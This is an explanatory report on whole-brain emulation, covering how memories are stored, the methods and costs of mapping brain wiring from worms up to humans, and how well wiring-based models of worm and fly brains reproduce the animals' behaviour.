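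A generic emulation would be enough for the route to superintelligence, but it would still need a lot of learned knowledge. Language, arithmetic and professional skills are also long-term memories that depend on what a particular brain has learned. If the scan lost them, the emulation would have to relearn them, perhaps over many years of its own time. A poor record of synaptic strengths might therefore be acceptable, but only if the emulation's plasticity worked properly.

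### Where does the brain keep its memories?

Long-term memories seem to depend on lasting structure rather than continuous activity. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain goes electrically silent, yet patients keep their memories. A scan of a dead brain would probably miss only the person's last thoughts and some very recent experiences. Synapses are the leading candidate for the lasting structure. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking.

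*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024 to find out how far they agree. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or on related topics. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. For several questions, respondents had to imagine a brain that scientists had preserved perfectly with chemical fixatives and cold storage.

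| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, and not of molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could scientists in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories? | median 41% |
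| How likely is it that an emulation with the original's memories could be built from a structural map, plus recordings from other members of the species? | median 40% |
| How likely is it if the recordings come from the same animal? | median 62% |

The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also didn't agree on how fine a scan would have to be. Most thought it could ignore the atomic details of molecules, but most also thought it would have to capture the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This could be consistent with the view of the 70.5% who located memories mainly in connections and their strengths. A memory might consist of synaptic strengths, while measuring those strengths might require counting receptors, as it does for silent synapses.

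The survey measures opinion, and only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group replied. The engram researchers gave a lower median for decoding memories, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference was not statistically significant. In written comments, some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation. The median guess for when human emulations would arrive was about 2125. The 40% and 62% figures may be too pessimistic for the route to superintelligence, because respondents were asked about an emulation that reproduced the original animal's memories, which a generic emulation would not have to do.

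### Does an emulation need molecular detail?

The physicist Richard Jones thinks even a complete map of the neurons would fall far short. In Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he criticises the idea of uploading, which he says treats the mind like an old arcade game that could run on a modern PC. The economist Robin Hanson summarises Jones's technical argument and answers it in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" is Hanson's word for emulations).

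As Hanson presents it, Jones argues that the brain may lack scale separation, meaning a level below which the details stop mattering. Engineers design computers so that programs do not depend on what individual electrons do, but brains evolved without any such design principle. Jones adds that biological computation is random because it depends on molecules. He concludes that the positions and connections of neurons are necessary but far from sufficient to specify the brain's state.

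Hanson replies that randomness is easy to imitate, and that most people who think emulation is possible expect scans to record chemistry as well as shape. He also says people have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems without modelling molecules.

The reply about randomness is convincing. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some molecules are so scarce at a synapse that a chance collision can decide whether a chemical chain reaction starts. As with the brain's other noise, the emulation only has to reproduce how often this happens. Hanson's appeal to existing models is weaker. A system that turns sound into nerve signals does not have to store decades of memories, so success there is weak evidence about the parts of the brain that do.

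The chemistry of learning is a harder test for Hanson's side. Sandberg and Bostrom report that about 200 substances take part in synaptic plasticity. They cite research suggesting that many of these substances share a few basic functions, such as starting or maintaining a change in a synapse's strength. If so, a handful of variables per synapse might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom think so few variables can account for most of what experimenters have observed, but they admit that there is no firm estimate of how complex a model synapse has to be.

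Jones could also be right about the scan but wrong about the model. Researchers might have to count the receptors at every synapse, but the model could store each count as a single number. That would make the scan much harder while barely enlarging the model. If the emulation instead had to follow the concentration of every protein, it would need about 10 exabytes, over a thousand times as much as the spiking network at level 4.

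Jones suggests "only very tentatively" that emulation is impossible, in a passage quoted on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He is certain only that nobody alive today will be uploaded. Even if he is right, a later generation could still build a generic emulation.

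## How is a brain's wiring mapped, and what would a human brain take?

Wiring is the part of a brain that researchers already know how to record. They have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm and the whole brain of a fruit fly, but their largest maps of mammalian brain cover pieces about the size of a grain of sand. To map a human brain the same way, they would have to slice and photograph about a million times as much tissue, then trace 86 billion neurons through the pictures.

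The pictures have to be sharp enough to trace the thinnest axons, which are only about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to span 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes, which use electrons instead of light, can show details much smaller than a synapse.

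### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The process starts with fixation, in which researchers pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies to lock the cells in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out under a microscope.

Next, researchers slice the tissue. In one common method, a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick and a machine collects them on a moving tape. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that one such machine can collect more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre. At that speed it would take more than eight years to slice a mouse brain, although a wider knife would help. In other methods, the microscope photographs the exposed face of the block, and then a knife or an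 ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next face. Researchers cannot photograph a layer again after it has been removed.

Imaging is slow because an electron beam covers little tissue at a time. Manufacturers have built microscopes with up to 91 beams that scan side by side. Such a machine can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions lower the average to between 100 and 200 million.

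Software then stacks the images. Sections stretch, fold and tear, so the same axon can appear in slightly different places on neighbouring images. Poor alignment is a major cause of later errors, although the best recent software misaligns as few as 0.06% of image pairs. If researchers first cut the brain into thicker slabs, some tissue is also missing at the cuts. Michal Januszewski of Google says in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his team uses a generative AI model to fill in these gaps, so that later programs can mostly ignore them.

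Another program traces the neurons by working out which voxels belong to the same cell, and a separate one looks for synapses. Tracing programs sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. Even very rare mistakes add up, because a one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. If the software loses the axon once in every 10,000 images, it will make five mistakes on average over that millimetre and trace the whole stretch correctly less than 1% of the time.

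People therefore have to find and correct the mistakes, a job known as proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the nearby branches of a single axon from a mouse pyramidal neuron, a common cell in the cortex with long, fine branches, takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $400 for one cell. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mammal's brain with electron microscopes.

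### Why not scan a living brain?

This process kills the animal and leaves its brain in slices. A scan of a living brain would avoid that, but no existing method comes close to the necessary detail. Functional MRI, the usual way of watching activity in a living human brain, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Light microscopes can pick out single cells in a living mouse, but they reach only 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep because brain tissue scatters light. Electrons pass only through very thin sections. X-rays go much deeper, but the doses needed for fine detail damage tissue.

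A living brain also shifts with every heartbeat and breath, and some of its synapses change within minutes. The scan could take years, and a preserved brain stays the same throughout. Better instruments could improve on today's scans of living brains, but tissue would still scatter light and X-rays would still damage cells.

### Which brains have researchers mapped?

The table follows the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

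| Animal | Part mapped | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | First map in 1986, about ten complete maps since, covering both sexes and several ages |
| Fruit fly, larva | Whole brain | Complete in 2023 |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Whole brain, about 140,000 neurons | Complete in 2024, with a nerve cord mapped separately in another female |
| Fruit fly, adult male | Brain and nerve cord together | Complete in 2025 |
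| Zebrafish, larva | Whole brain, in several animals | Imaged and traced by software, proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with some 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons proofread at first release |

The biologists who made the worm map had planned to use a computer. Gerry Rubin, who was a student at their laboratory in Cambridge, told International Business Times Australia that they took about two years to realise computers were far too weak. They instead traced the neurons by hand, with coloured markers on photographic prints. The work took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, and mapping the female fly's brain also took more than a decade, though it has over 400 times as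 many neurons.

Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia report more than 300 million connections in the male fly, six times the number of synapses given earlier for an adult fly. The male map includes the nerve cord, and the two projects may also have counted connections differently. With maps of both sexes, researchers can begin to separate the wiring all flies share from what varies.

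The mouse sample came from the MICrONS project. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that more than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, cutting the cubic millimetre into 25,000 layers and producing 1.6 petabytes of data. Before killing the mouse, they showed it films and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. The result is unusually useful for emulation because it includes both the wiring and the activity of the same cells. The human sample, which came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy, has no such recording and is less than a millionth of a human brain.

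Both of these maps are less complete than the fly's. Software has traced the cells and found the synapses, but people have checked only about 2% of the mouse neurons and under 1% of the human ones. An emulation built from such a map would contain many neurons with missing branches or branches that belong to other cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In their shorter summary, they project a fall towards $1 by 2030. Most of the fall so far came from projects on small animals, and a mammal's neurons are larger, more complicated in shape and harder to proofread.

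The next step up in size is 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme that included two projects on this scale. One, led by Harvard, is mapping part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in government funding priorities seem to have affected the project in early 2025, but the technical work appeared to continue. The other, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, plans to run two 91-beam microscopes. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a programme at the laboratory that mapped the worm's wiring. The programme aims to go from the first complete maps of vertebrate brains to the mouse "and beyond".

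### Making the tissue bigger

Expansion microscopy gets around the limits of light microscopes by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly in every direction. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to develop LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. They expanded a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold, stained all its proteins and photographed it with a standard laboratory microscope. Software traced the neurons and people proofread the tracings, which were comparable in accuracy to the best electron-microscope maps. By labeling particular proteins in the same sample, the team could also tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones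 and identify gap junctions.

LICONN reduces the need for microscopes that cost millions of dollars and adds some of the information that a bare wiring map lacks. But it does not yet save time, because the team recorded about 17 million voxels a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of a multi-beam electron microscope. The sample was only about 0.001 cubic millimetres, or two millionths of a mouse brain.

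Larger samples will bring new problems. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. It would have to be cut to fit under any microscope, but there is no reliable way to cut such tissue before or after it expands. Uneven swelling could also distort the wiring over long distances, and axons could be lost wherever two pieces failed to line up.

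### Barcodes and automatic proofreading

E11 Bio tries to make proofreading easier by marking each neuron. In its system, PRISM, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain of a living mouse, and each neuron produces its own combination of them. After the mouse dies, researchers expand the tissue five-fold and stain for the proteins a few at a time. The combination works like a barcode, so two axon fragments with the same one probably belong to the same neuron, even if they are hundreds of micrometres apart. A torn or lost section therefore does much less harm than it would if software had to follow the axon through every image.

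Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus in 2025, and found that automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with the barcodes than with a single colour. The barcodes would not be unique in a whole brain. If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so an average of about 270 would share each barcode, and software would still need their shapes and positions to tell them apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even with 25 proteins, some 10 million neurons in a human brain, a small fraction of the total, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Position would often be enough to distinguish the two.

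Getting the genes into every neuron is a bigger obstacle. The viruses can travel through the blood, but even a good one reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Living cells have to make the proteins, so a person would need to receive the viruses before death to have their brain mapped this way. Electron microscopy doesn't require this treatment.

Google's PATHFINDER also aims to speed up proofreading, but with software alone. It joins traced fragments into many possible neurons, and a second AI model, which processes a larger area, scores how plausible each shape is. Januszewski and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that this increased proofreading speed 84-fold. Their test used high-quality images from one kind of electron microscope, so the gain might be smaller with worse images. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the system can proofread about 67,200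 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or some 3,700 years of full-time work if those are hours of human work.

X-rays could reduce the slicing, because they can image much thicker pieces of tissue. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain this way and has already reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, a single beamline (the X-ray source and its instruments) could image a human brain in a little over two years. The voxels will be 300 nanometres wide, which is small enough to count cells and follow large bundles of axons but too large to show synapses. Reducing the width to 15 nanometres would multiply the number of voxels by 8,000. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

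### What would a mouse brain cost?

In 2023 the British charity Wellcome published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Its summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, recommends aiming for a complete map in 10 to 15 years and says manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the plan's costs at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and says the work would take up to 17 years in total. E11 Bio, which adapted the same figures, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer.

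Maximilian Schons, who wrote *Building Brains on a Computer* and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, thinks it could now be done in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER.

Proofreading accounts for most of the difference. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement held for a whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to $83–250 million. Some of the original estimate also reflects wages. It allows $70,000 to $210,000 for each of 100,000 person-years, while an outsourced proofreader at $10 an hour costs about $20,000 a year.

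But cheaper proofreading doesn't bring the total down to $100 million, because imaging, alignment and tracing would still cost $1 billion or more on the older figures. Schons therefore also needs much cheaper imaging, from light microscopes, and much cheaper computing. The three advances he relies on have worked separately, on samples no larger than a tiny fraction of a mouse brain, and their benefits may not combine fully. For example, PATHFINDER has been shown to work on electron-microscope images, but the barcodes need a light microscope.

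A figure of around $1 billion for a mouse connectome looks better supported. Zanichelli and colleagues use it as the budget threshold in their cost projections, although they also list a first mouse connectome among the projects that $100 million or more could fund. Collins and colleagues expect an electron-microscope map to cost at least several hundred million dollars, and think it feasible within about a decade if someone fully automates tracing.

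Some practical difficulties would remain even with enough money. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary by Abbott and colleagues, points out that researchers would have to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and slice it without losing sections. Staining has since improved, so the chemicals can now penetrate a whole mouse brain consistently.

### From the mouse to the human brain

Scanning times are easiest to compare in microscope-years, where one microscope-year is one microscope running for a year. Taking the mouse brain as 500 cubic millimetres, slightly larger than the figure given earlier, it contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres each. A 91-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second records about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ in a year. The scan would therefore take

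5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 80 microscope-years,

or 20 microscopes for four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

LICONN, which uses expansion microscopy, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. A faster light microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times as many as LICONN. If it could image LICONN's samples at the same level of detail, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

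| Method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | Projected from the machine's speed |
| Electron, 61 beams | 438 | 1.05 million | Actual scan of 1 mm³ of human cortex |
| Electron, improved single beam | 140 | 333,000 | Projected from a new microscope |
| LICONN | about 370 | about 900,000 | Actual scan of 0.001 mm³ |
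| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | about 7 | about 16,000 | Hypothetical |
| Lattice light-sheet with 4.5-fold expansion | 4.7 | about 11,000 | Hypothetical |

The figures for the 61-beam, single-beam and light-sheet microscopes come from Collins and colleagues. The 61-beam scan took more than five times as long per cubic millimetre as calculated for 91 beams. It averaged only about 67 million voxels a second over its 326 days, and it needed nearly twice as many voxels because each was about half the volume. The 190,000 figure is therefore close to a best case for electron microscopes of this type. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest elsewhere that 40 to 50 of the 91-beam machines would need five years for a mouse, which is 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of 80.

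The 16,000 figure is much less certain. ExA-SPIM is fast because its voxels are large, each at least 1,000 nanometres across in the expanded gel. To match LICONN's voxels, which cover less than 10 nanometres of the original tissue, researchers would have to expand the brain about 100-fold. Collins and colleagues conclude that even 24-fold expansion would leave ExA-SPIM's images too coarse for a connectome. A lens now in development should help, but a sharper lens usually captures a smaller area, which would slow the imaging somewhat.

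The light-sheet estimate has a better experimental basis. Wang and colleagues illuminated a mouse's olfactory bulb with a thin sheet of light, photographed the top layer, dissolved it with ultraviolet light and moved on to the next. They imaged 259 cubic millimetres of expanded tissue in ten days. But they had expanded the tissue only two-fold, and could follow axons but not all the dendrites and synapses. The estimate in the table is based on the assumption that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough and would cause no new problems.

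These uncertainties greatly affect the price. To finish in five years at the 91-beam rate, a project would need 38,000 electron microscopes. At $4 million each, the price of the 61-beam model, they would cost about $150 billion before maintenance. At ExA-SPIM's rate, the project would need 3,200 light microscopes, which at $175,000 to $250,000 each would cost less than $1 billion altogether. Each extra round of staining for different proteins would add to the scanning time.

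Slicing and storage look more manageable. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 automatic slicing machines with wider knives could section a human brain for electron microscopy in about 11 years, and more machines would shorten that. They estimate that hard disks for the raw images would cost about $2.3 billion, assuming 18-nanometre voxels and no compression. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan at 10 nanometres would produce about 600 terabits of data a second. Compression could reduce this to about 5 terabits a second, which a large data centre could easily handle.

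Proofreading a map of a whole human brain would be impossible with today's methods. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year. Even if the work went 84 times faster, it would take 1.8 million person-years. A human map therefore depends on software that needs almost no human help. Even at $1 per neuron, the price that Zanichelli and colleagues project for 2030, the total would be $86 billion.

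Collins and colleagues think electron microscopy is unlikely to produce a human connectome for a very long time. They suggest that expansion microscopy might produce one in 25 to 50 years, but call this highly uncertain. Someone who wanted an emulation for its abilities would have to pay for only one finished map, though they might have to scan more than one brain to get it.

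## Do models built from wiring maps behave like the animals?

A wiring map lists cells and connections, but researchers still have to turn it into a working model. The roundworm and the fruit fly are the best animals for testing whether this works, because researchers have complete maps of both and can compare the models with living animals. Models of both now reproduce a few behaviours, but several also relied on recordings of brain activity, training on a task or a simulated body with its own walking program, so it is often hard to tell how much the wiring contributed.

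### Models of the worm

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, yet nobody has emulated a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of other data. Nobody could switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and the worm bends so much that it is hard to follow single neurons through a recording. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, starting from its ion channels. Its modellers had electrical recordings for only a few of those channels and had to infer other values from different species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the model gets no feedback from its own movements.

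Zhao and colleagues added that feedback in BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. The neurons are multi-compartment models, divided into short sections whose voltages are calculated separately. They contain 14 types of ion channel and drive 96 muscles in a soft simulated body. The body's movement through its surroundings changes what the sensory neurons detect. The model worm follows a chemical towards its source in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between cells, the network's normal activity broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward.

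BAAIWorm's neural activity also resembles recordings from real worms, because an optimisation program adjusted the model's synapses until it did. The match therefore shows that the worm's wiring can produce this activity if the synapses have suitable properties, but not that real worms' synapses have those properties. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and set the others by grouping cells with similar functions. The model's only behaviour is the zigzag, whereas real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn which smells go with food.

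Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested more directly how well the wiring predicts activity. They engineered worms whose neurons glowed when active and could be switched on with light. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, activating one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 pairs, or about 6%.

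The team then stimulated the same neurons in a model based on the wiring map. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall agreement was poor. R², which equals 1 when predictions are perfect, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many neurons joined by a direct synapse had no reliable effect on each other, while some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

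The model might have failed only because its synapses had the wrong strengths or the wrong signs (excitatory instead of inhibitory, or the reverse). For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a neuropeptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule). Randi and colleagues therefore used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The model then agreed better with the measurements, but the agreement was still poor.

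This is partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms with a defect in this release, the wiring predicted activity somewhat better, but still badly. Some of these signals acted in less than a second, so modellers cannot treat them all as slow changes of mood or arousal.

The experiment has limits. The worms could not move, and the engineered strain was less active than normal worms. Individual differences might also explain some of the mismatch, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worm may also be an unusually hard case, since most of its neurons do not spike and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Still, the result counts against building an emulation from wiring alone, because the worm's wiring was a poor guide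 to its activity even though researchers have mapped it more often than any other animal's.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

Wiring has been a better guide to behavior in the fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built close to the simplest plausible model of a whole fly brain in four steps.

1. They took the 127,400 proofread neurons in the female fly's map and counted the synapses from each neuron to every other.
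2. They used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, based on the microscope images, to decide its sign. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate became inhibitory and all others excitatory.
3. They multiplied each synapse count by +1 or −1, and then by a constant of 0.275 millivolts, to get the strength of the connection.
4. They made every neuron an identical point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires if it reaches −45, and then resets and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds.

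Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / 20 ms,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ its resting voltage and *g* the input it is currently receiving. When a neuron fires, *g* in each of its target cells jumps by the strength of the connection after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, then fades within a few milliseconds. Positive input raises the voltage, negative input lowers it, and without input it gradually returns to *v*₀. With these numbers, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

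The constant in step 3 was the only value the team fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The team therefore partly built in MN9's response to sugar, but they did not fit the constant to any other result.

They then made chosen neurons fire in the model and checked its predictions in living flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. The team also activated 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time. Ten of the 11 types that the model had predicted would activate MN9 made flies extend the proboscis, as did four of the 95 types for which it had predicted no effect.

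The model got 101 of 106 predictions right. However, most cell types have nothing to do with the proboscis, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 92 times. The model's ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than its overall score.

The best evidence comes from predictions that contradicted expectations. Researchers had thought that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e attracted flies to salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though less strongly than neurons that detect bitter tastes. The team then activated the Ir94e neurons in living flies. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water, but still responded to strong sugar water. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

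The model also correctly predicted activity in the grooming circuit. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae make a fly clean them with its front legs, and two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in the circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this cell, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancelled out the second group's effect.

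Altogether, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with the experiments. Without the 106-type test and its many easy negatives, the figure was 84%. Changing the fitted constant by 30% in either direction lowered the 91% figure to between 85% and 88%. The exact wiring mattered. With the real connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every run, but with randomly shuffled strengths, it did so in only one of 100.

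Some of the model's errors probably come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, while many real neurons fire all the time. An inhibitory neuron in the model therefore has no effect unless other neurons are already active. This probably explains why the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding, since Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also got a type called Usnea wrong, and further experiments suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The predictions also depend on which connections are assumed to be inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

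Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they tested only taste and grooming circuits. The model also would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires a diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Still, a wiring map and some rough assumptions can be enough to predict correctly how a signal travels from a fly's senses to its muscles, at least for short, reflex-like responses.

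### One wiring map, many patterns of activity

Vision is harder to model this way because detecting motion depends on timing. To detect which way something is moving, a neuron must compare signals from different parts of the eye at slightly different moments. A wiring map contains little information about how quickly each cell responds.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues filled in the missing values by training. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because the fly's visual system repeats the same circuit for each facet of the eye, they could give all neurons of a type the same properties. That left only 734 unknown numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. They ran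 the model on film clips and adjusted those numbers until a second network could compute the motion in the clips from the model's activity. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

The team trained the model without any recordings of brain activity, then compared it with 26 published studies of living flies. Cells in the fly's visual system prefer either increases or decreases in brightness. The median prediction from the team's ten best models was correct for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured this preference. The models also correctly predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion. A model with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted brightness preferences well, but not direction preferences. A model that was trained but had only a rough map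 of which cell types connect predicted both poorly.

The team trained 50 versions with the same wiring on the same task, but the versions did not all work the same way. In real flies, one kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion. It did so in some versions, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The versions that matched real flies did best on the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for those with the direction reversed. The reversed versions had also swapped the roles of two cell types that feed into T4. A modeller with the complete map and a good score could therefore still have the mechanism wrong. Recording from one of these two cell types in a real fly would be enough to rule out the reversed versions.

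Lappalainen and colleagues tested how well a network's wiring predicts its activity, using artificial networks trained to read handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task and compared the two networks' activity. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. When 80% existed, it fell to 0.38, because there were many more ways to do the task. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Real brains are sparsely connected, which helps modellers, but measuring synaptic strengths would help them more.

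Recordings from more parts of the visual system have given less encouraging results. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2025 preprint in which Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University compared such models with the responses of living flies. The models often predicted correctly whether a cell preferred light or dark spots, but were less reliable on details. Many relied on the incorrect assumption that larger neurons respond to a larger part of the visual field. Cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond similarly. Clandinin thinks the models provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not accurate enough to show what each neuron does.

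### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted the company's video of a virtual fly on X. The fly walks towards some banana, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats, while a display beside it shows flickering brain activity. A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

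Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, published on 10 March 2026, describes something much more modest. The company had mostly joined existing models together. For the brain, it used the model by Shiu and colleagues. Philip Shiu, the lead author, is now Eon's head of engineering and also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Eon added Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system and took the body from NeuroMechFly, an anatomical model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

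The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and calculates how the rest of the brain responds. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands that move the body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats. Eon says that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

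Most of the output neurons that Eon uses are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon uses only a handful. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, another sets forward speed, and a few more trigger grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the motor neuron that Shiu and colleagues studied.

The brain model produces commands such as "go forward", and separate programs, already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, turn them into movements of the individual leg joints. In a real fly, the nerve cord does this, but Eon's fly has no model of it. The company compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

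Eon acknowledges other limits in its post. It calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Staff chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron affects the body. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon also warns that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

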